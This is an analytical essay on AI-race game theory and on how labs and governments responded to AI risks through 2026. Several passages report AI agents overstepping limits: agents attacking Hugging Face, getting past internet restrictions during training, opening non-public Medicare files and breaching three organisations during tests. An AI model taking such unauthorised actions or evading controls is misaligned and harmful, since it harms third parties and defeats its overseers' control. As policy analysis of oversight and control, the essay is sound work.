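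These teams know exactly how risky each safety level is and still accept high risks. Accurate information about their rivals' progress makes matters worse. A laboratory may slow down when it learns more about how AI systems fail, but it may hurry when it learns that a competitor has almost caught up.

However, the result is a weak argument for secrecy because the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Companies might do better to reveal how careful they are while keeping secret how capable their next AI system will be.

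### Could self-interest lead states to a moratorium?

Governments could change the companies' game by binding all of them at once, but governments also compete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for a national race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every mental task. It rests on four assumptions:

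1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who that is.
4. Other countries are racing or soon will be.

On these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the companies at 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that supporters of racing have the payoffs wrong. In their view, racing makes several disasters more likely, including an AI takeover and a war in which one state attacks another to stop it from getting AGI first, and the winner would suffer from these too. They also doubt that being first would bring complete domination. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think a country can influence whether its opponents race.

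*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. It models two states that could build superintelligence. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A state that pauses takes full precautions and is more likely to lose the race. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

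For two equally capable states, the formulas give the following thresholds. The winner's advantage is the share of the prize that the loser does not get.

| | A mutual pause is stable above | A state pauses even if its rival races above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 70%, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

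Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, racing and stopping are both stable outcomes, so the states need to trust each other to stop, as do the companies above 18%. Above the higher threshold, each state stops out of self-interest. Greater uncertainty about who would win makes stopping more attractive, because racing is less likely to succeed.

An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty, and the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. The stronger state pauses, even if its rival races, once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 1.4 times the value of the prize. The weaker state keeps racing until the harm reaches 3.6 times that value, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

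Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly fear a loss of control, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023 onwards. This shows that concern spread, but not that any leader thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be 1.6 times an opponent's gain if that leader lost the race. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about whether the nation survives in twenty.

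### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation for the change. According to The Next Web, Amodei published an essay calling AI a "serious civilisational challenge" on 27 January, four weeks before the new policy took effect. The change fits the game, in which a company that promises to slow down whatever its rivals do can end up with nothing, while a company with a comfortable lead can pause and still be ahead afterwards.

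Anthropic was still willing to risk revenue and its lead over competitors, but it would no longer promise in advance to accept falling behind. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that at about the same time, the company refused the Pentagon's demand to use its Claude models for "all lawful uses", at the risk of losing a powerful customer. It also held its Mythos model back from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Amodei later wrote that this delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

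In June Anthropic raised the possibility of a slowdown that all the leading developers would join and could verify. Tech Trenches dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse. But a sincere company would also make a conditional offer if it thought q was above 18% and did not trust the others, so we cannot tell from the wording whether the offer is sincere. Anthropic's actions when a rival accepts would be better evidence.

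### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By 30 July, Axios was reporting Altman's statement that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, so the company acted within ten days of that finding.

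The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for only a little over two weeks and then released it to a limited group of users. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra on 3 September, 45 days after it traced the attack to its own agents.

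A company that fixed a specific problem and moved on could have responded this way, as could one that paused only until the publicity faded. The response to the next incident is some evidence of a change of belief. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September the company had announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The harm seems to have been much smaller than in July, but the response was quicker and broader.

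The stakes had also changed, because officials were by then investigating the company. The Associated Press links the pause to a different trigger, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If that is right, OpenAI took longer to act than the Press Trust's account suggests.

A few days later Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The company did this shortly after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, so it does not always race when its rival does.

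However, an AI system that exceeds its instructions can harm paying customers, who can sue or leave, so OpenAI would have borne much of the loss from releasing the system. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a release when the danger threatens its own business, as the interest account predicts. A better test of its concern for everyone else would be a model that was reliable for customers but gave dangerous help to a few people who wanted to misuse it.

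OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause had "a real competitive cost". It gives no figure, and outsiders cannot easily calculate one. The company also complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In the game, this lack of trust keeps both companies racing, though OpenAI did pause without a guarantee that anyone else would.

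### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. The delay combines two different problems, the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it then took to report it.

| Interval | Length | What happened |
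|---|---|---|
| 18 June to August | 44 to 74 days | OpenAI did not know |
| August to 10 September | 10 to 40 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |

Detection took more than half of the total time, whichever day in August OpenAI found out. During those weeks nobody at the company knew there was anything to disclose, so fear of embarrassment does not directly explain the delay. Nobody had misjudged a warning either, because there was none. The failure was in detection, the first of the five steps in a response. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which would make such failures more common.

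Economic interests may still have played an indirect part. A company decides how much to spend on checking what its agents have done, and searching old records does not produce a new model. OpenAI's budget and staffing for monitoring before June would help show whether it searched thoroughly and missed the access, or barely searched.

The delay before disclosure is easier to link to economic interests, because OpenAI had something to hide. But it also needed time to confirm which files the agent had opened and whether it had copied them, and to work out which authority to tell. Ten days would be reasonable for this, while forty would need more explanation.

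OpenAI was faster to disclose its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, doing so on 21 July, a day after discovering it. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public on 16 July, so secrecy was no longer possible. The difference in speed is what one would expect if companies disclose quickly when others are about to find out. However, this compares only two incidents, and a large attack on another company is more urgent than an incident that may have gone no further than access to files.

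When OpenAI released Astra, its most important product, on 3 September, it knew about the Medicare files but had not told the Australian government. The launch gave it a motive to wait, but does not prove that it waited for that reason. Dated messages between the staff who found the access, the company's lawyers and its executives could show why it waited. If the lawyers were still working out on 3 September what had happened, the timing of the launch was probably a coincidence.

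The two intervals need different remedies. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would shorten the second but not the first, and it might discourage companies from looking for incidents. Requiring companies to keep records and let outsiders inspect them would help with detection.

### Anthropic halts tests and training

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during faulty safety tests. The incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its records and so disclose the incidents sooner than it otherwise would have.

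Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that training of some unreleased models stopped for several weeks. The company announced this on 31 August, so the pause must have begun within a few weeks of the July disclosure. Most of the time between the earliest incident and the response passed before the public knew anything was wrong.

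Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Teams had to meet set security criteria before they could return to product work. This requirement shows more commitment than a fixed end date would, because the company would lose more product development time if the security work ran late.

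Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its formal pledge to do so six months earlier. OpenAI had made its own pause public by then, but Anthropic did not announce its pause until several weeks in, so the companies do not seem to have been carrying out a bargain. Both had just learned that their systems could break into other people's. Axios adds that neither company was stopping, but shared information of this kind may slow companies more than a written promise does, at least while the memory is fresh.

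### The September call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of badly behaved agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

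The essay came 53 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Amodei did not think he should have acted much sooner. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned how powerful models fail by studying the weak models of the time. He called current models a "gold mine" for such research. His case that the earlier response was not too slow is plausible, but it also suits his company, which spent those three years catching up with OpenAI.

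He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check a company's safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This step slows a company the least, since it can keep training models at full speed while evaluators watch. It is also a sensible place to start, because people can't trust a limit without a way to check it.

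Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, The Indian Express reports. Their quick agreement suggests that they had already accepted the argument and were waiting for someone else to go first. But agreeing was easy, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to build its computing infrastructure and AI faster.

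Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He may think the danger is smaller, that each company can manage its own share of it, or that Meta has more to gain by catching up. Whatever his reason, the game suggests that one well-funded company outside an agreement could be enough to keep the others racing.

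Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who would benefit from a slowdown. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, and a slowdown could preserve that lead. The company had also been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but does not want the industry to police itself.

A small change to the two-company game supports part of this criticism. Suppose that when both companies race, the leader earns 60 and the follower 40, and that slowing down together costs each a tenth of its earnings. A company that races alone still earns 100. The leader then keeps to an agreement if q is above about 15%, but the follower does so only if q is above 21%. If both put the risk at 18%, the leader sincerely wants the agreement, but the follower would break it. A leader's support for slowing down is therefore weaker evidence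 of danger than a follower's, but it does not show that the leader is lying.

### Would an agreement be legal?

Companies that wanted to slow down together might also fear antitrust action, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines Anthropic's idea of a coordinated pause and warns that US competition law might prevent it.

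A company that believed in the danger and trusted its rivals could still refuse to sign an agreement for fear of prosecution. That fear is an interest, but it has little to do with wanting to win the race. A company could also use the law as an excuse. Amodei asked the government for permission to coordinate, while Altman replied on 13 September that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work. Both may be right, since shared evaluators probably raise fewer legal problems than an agreed limit on training.

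An exemption would help distinguish between these explanations. If companies signed an agreement soon after getting one, the law would probably have been the obstacle. If they found new reasons to wait, competition would be the more likely cause.

### What the companies did in November

Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment.

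Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next AI model from November to January 2027, and could start later if the security work is not good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Small-scale research continued.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay put almost half of that lead at risk. Anthropic risked more this way than a company does by writing a letter or an essay, which is evidence against the idea that competition leaves companies no room to slow down.

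The actual cost is less clear. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot confirm when pretraining begins. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not interrupt current sales. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

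One reason to believe the delay was real is that Anthropic had already mentioned it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. This was five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as an example to the industry.

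A more revealing measure is Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The company is therefore asking for a delay four to six times as long as the one it will accept alone. Its belief about the danger is the same in both cases, but only the law would make its rivals wait too. The comparison therefore comes close to measuring the effect of competition directly, though Anthropic describes the 14 days as a trial and may extend it.

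Amodei believes that competition can also encourage safety. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. In the game, this would raise the payoff from slowing down while a rival races, but that payoff would have to rise from 0 to more than 50 before a company would do so. The method therefore probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice.

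Amodei admits that being ahead, which gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he thinks are still far from adequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example without being in first place.

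OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. Amodei would let public authorities block training or release. In the game, penalties can sustain an agreement when q is between 2% and 18%, but a voluntary standard works only if companies think the danger is above 18% and trust each other.

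The two proposals also differ in what rivals would learn about one another. OpenAI plans to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. If the figures became comparable, each company would learn how close its rivals were, which Armstrong and colleagues found can make a race more dangerous. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a company had delayed training or met a safety standard without revealing how capable its next model was.

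## How governments respond to different AI risks

Amodei wants public authorities to be able to block a dangerous AI model, a power that only governments can create. Governments have acted within days on some AI risks and have done almost nothing about others. The table compares government responses to five risks up to early December 2026, mainly in the United States, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters.

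| Risk | What is at stake | How visible the harm is | Who pays for the remedy | How long the response took | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made intimate imagery | Privacy and safety of the people shown | High, because victims can point to the image | Makers of "nudify" apps, and online platforms | US law: 11 months from bill to signature. EU ban: about a year from the first proposal to amend the AI Act | Yes |
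| Cyberattacks on banks and infrastructure | Savings, payments and essential services | High after an attack, lower before | Banks, and AI companies that delay a release | Days to an emergency meeting, 8 weeks to a presidential order | Bank supervision does, but the review of new models is voluntary |
| Loss of a national lead | Military and commercial advantage over China | Low, though officials can count chips | Nvidia, other chip sellers and their customers | 18 days from a scandal to a new rule, but over two years from the first attempt in Congress | Yes |
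| Job losses | Incomes and social stability | High for each worker, but AI's part is hard to prove | Taxpayers, employers or AI companies | No major federal law yet | No |
| Loss of control over AI | Human life and the whole social order | Low, apart from occasional incidents | Frontier AI companies and their investors | 10 weeks from OpenAI's July disclosure to a White House accord | The accord does not, but some state and EU laws do |

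### Intimate images and the EU's amended AI Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The House passed it 409 to 2.

Although the law came soon after senators introduced the bill in June 2024, it came more than seven years after people began posting AI-made sexual images of women in late 2017. The images were visible throughout that time, but new tools later let anyone, including schoolchildren, make them in seconds.

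The European Union has treated AI risks differently within one law, the AI Act. The Act puts duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties would otherwise have applied six days after the amendments took effect. The amendments also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

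The economic and misperception accounts both predict this result. The high-risk duties would cost thousands of European businesses money, while hardly any respectable company defends nudify apps. But the harms also differ in visibility, since an applicant may never find out that a biased system rejected them. Another reason for the postponement was administrative, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

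The postponement is weak evidence of how governments respond to catastrophic risk, because the high-risk duties mostly concern discrimination and product safety. The rules for general-purpose AI models address catastrophic risk more directly. Since August 2025, companies that train the most capable of these models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, as scheduled. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

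The EU kept its date for rules that address a less visible danger and burden some of the world's richest companies. That decision is hard to explain on either the interest account or the misperception account. A defender of the interest account could reply that most of those companies are American, so Europeans bear little of the cost.

France's change of position supports that reply. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such regulation. Warnings about AI had grown louder during those months, but France had also gained a company to protect, Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". If misperception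 had been the obstacle, better information should have made France more supportive of the rules, although its officials had also seen more evidence of AI's benefits by then.

### What financial authorities did about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. On 7 April US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to discuss it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems.

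Other countries followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. Reuters (2026) reported that by 12 April British regulators and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of meetings due within two weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reports that the group due to meet includes the heads of Britain's eight largest banks.

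These authorities acted before any known attack on a bank, which shows that governments don't always need a disaster before they act. However, the steps they took were easy. They warned banks and encouraged them to prepare, and some Wall Street banks began testing the model on their own systems. Many of the American executives were already in Washington for another meeting. Anthropic voluntarily kept the model from the public, and no authority announced a new rule that week.

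Existing powers also helped, because officials could act without asking a legislature for permission. The Federal Reserve has examiners who know the banks well, and regulators already make banks hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational failures.

A bank also has more reason to cooperate with regulators than an AI company does. In the first section's invented example, a decision-maker who bears a larger share of the cost of acting than of the loss acts only if the yearly risk is above 12%, while one who bears equal shares acts if it is above 1%. A bank whose customers lose their savings is closer to bearing equal shares, so its regulator meets less resistance.

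The misperception account can also explain the speed. Anthropic's tests gave officials specific new evidence, and they acted on it almost at once, even though the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Powell's presence signalled concern about the financial system as a whole, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg.

### From a 90-day review to a 30-day one

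The government then turned to AI companies. On 5 May the Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced that several developers had agreed to give it early access to their models, according to the consulting firm EY. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that he had scrapped a similar review 17 months earlier.

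The president restored a policy he had abolished, so he probably changed his mind about something. New evidence about the danger is a plausible reason, because the order came eight weeks after the meeting with the banks and focused on cybersecurity.

But the order was weaker than an earlier draft, which would have given the government 90 days of access before release. The final order asked for only a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land cites a consultant who says Trump put off signing the earlier draft after objections from industry, including from the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks. EY also reports that officials and industry worried about the effect on innovation.

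The most likely reason for the change is the cost to companies, since nothing suggests that the danger had fallen by two-thirds in the meantime. But a shorter review isn't necessarily worse. If testers can find the main dangers in a month, two more months would delay products for little benefit. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version.

The White House called AI companies together again on 4 August to settle how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House did not publish the resulting rulebook, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how demanding the system is.

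### Exported chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to keep the American lead in AI. A rival can also catch up by copying, for example by training its model on a better model's answers, but officials can block chip shipments more easily.

These restrictions are expensive for Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies. Its lobbying preceded the partial reopening of the Chinese market in December 2025. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

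The US government tightened the policy again that autumn. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist.

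Ignorance is a poor explanation for the earlier delay, because the House had passed a bill aimed at the same chip rentals, the Remote Access Security Act, in September 2024. It did not become law. Lau and colleagues also describe reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

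The scandal mainly made inaction embarrassing and revealed little about what China could do with rented chips. The quick response therefore seems to reflect a change in politicians' incentives more than a change in their beliefs about the technology. Leaders of both parties in the House then supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

However, the existence of controls suggests that a powerful company cannot always block a costly remedy. Fear of China seems to have outweighed Nvidia's interests for most of the period.

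### Job losses

Threats to social order do not reliably bring fast government action, as the response to AI-related job losses suggests. Mass unemployment could cause unrest, and voters do not need technical knowledge to worry about it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on these job losses. Yet federal measures for workers were still proposals in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

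This counts against the claim that governments protect social order quickly. It is weaker evidence against the narrower prediction from the discussion of rearmament, that governments act quickly when a danger threatens the economic order and the remedy does not. Large-scale income support would need new taxes, and a limit on automation would restrict what owners may do with their businesses. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees want to tax AI and data centres and to remove a rule that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. Both changes would reduce the return on AI investment.

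It may also be too early to call the response slow. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 research paper for the London think tank Chatham House by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, mentions two different forecasts. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years. Both could be right, because a job can change without disappearing. But a government that believes Acemoglu has little reason to rebuild its tax system now. Large job losses clearly caused by AI would be a better test of whether governments are slow to respond.

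### Loss of control: the White House accord

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face was a warning event for loss of control. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 70 days later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four commitments:

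- Internal controls that monitor models in training and use, including to stop them from hacking.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The accord is voluntary and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If they keep to that schedule, the last of the four layers will start work more than six months after OpenAI's disclosure.

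The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A victim who sued a careless AI company might therefore cite the accord.

This response differed from the one to Mythos more in substance than in speed. Officials met bank executives in the same week that the Mythos warning became public, and they met AI companies in August, only two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, though the August meeting also dealt with confusion over existing rules. Trump asked companies to let the government examine new models after Mythos, but he endorsed what he called "self-policing" after AI agents had actually broken into another company. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think the White House "went in the other direction".

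A stronger warning therefore brought an approach that relied more on the companies. This is hard to explain by misperception alone. Trump may have thought that the companies had fixed the problem, or have seen the attack as an ordinary security failure. But according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he also regards AI as an engine of the American stock market and essential to global competition. Those reasons for restraint would remain even if he fully accepted the danger.

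On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The report may lead to action, but for now it postpones a decision.

### State laws and proposals in Congress

Several states have gone further than the accord. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier AI companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's or user's control and causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois requires safety audits. California added a process for validating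 AI auditors in October 2026, according to an article Crowell & Moring published that month.

These laws bind companies but cost them little. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount about every ten minutes. The laws also restrict little, since a company may keep training a dangerous model as long as it publishes its plans and reports what goes wrong.

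California's record is one of the clearer tests of whether cost affects AI regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there, so the state has unusually strong reasons to protect their investment. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a cheaper bill, SB 53. The state, the governor and the danger were the same, so the difference in cost may explain the different outcomes. But the design of SB 1047 may have mattered too, since Newsom's stated objection was that it singled out models by size instead of by how people used them. New evidence about AI had also accumulated between the two decisions.

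Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Some lawmakers want AI companies to maintain a "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence permanently. The Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas would be in a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state law.

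In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The lack of a federal law despite this concern is hard to explain by public ignorance, although legislators can't tell from a vague wish for slower progress which bill to support.

### Britain and China

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 after promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator. Kraus observed in 2025 that Britain kept delaying its legislation while also publishing a plan for AI opportunities. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the government concentrated on attracting American investment and bringing its business environment closer to that of the United States.

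The British government has not been slow to act on every AI risk. It had the heads of its largest banks preparing for a briefing on Mythos within days, and in 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent. The economic-interest explanation fits the British case well, because the stalled frontier AI law is the measure most likely to annoy American investors. But such a law is also harder to write than a briefing or a new criminal offence.

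China has been quick to regulate AI services that imitate people, such as virtual companions. Regulators published draft rules in December 2025, and the final version took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft required services to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to step in when users seemed emotionally dependent. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reports that two of the country's largest technology companies planned to withdraw features because of the rules.

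China's rules on virtual companions imposed costs on powerful companies to deal with a social danger, which gives some support to the simple claim about social order. China could do this partly because its regulators face no independent legislature, courts or opposition party. Virtual companions are also a small part of China's AI industry. The rules do not limit the training of more capable models, so they provide little evidence of how China would respond to a danger if addressing it threatened the country's ability to compete.

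Governments have discussed that question but haven't agreed on any limit. In September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A channel like this could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

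### How each account fares

| Risk | Interest account | Misperception account |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate imagery | **Fits.** Few powerful companies lose much from a ban. | **Partly fits.** Victims can show the harm, but lawmakers could have seen it for years. |
| Cyberattacks | **Fits.** Banks bear much of the loss, and the review of new models shrank after industry objected. | **Fits.** New evidence moved officials within days and led Trump to reverse a policy. |
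| Loss of a national lead | **Partly fits.** Nvidia won looser rules in 2025 but has faced expensive controls since 2022. | **Does not fit.** The harm is hard to see, yet the controls bind, and the delay over rented chips continued after the House had voted on it. |
| Job losses | **Fits in its narrow form.** The remedies would tax or restrict AI investment. The simple claim about social order fails. | **Partly fits.** Experts disagree about the scale, but politicians discuss the danger constantly. |
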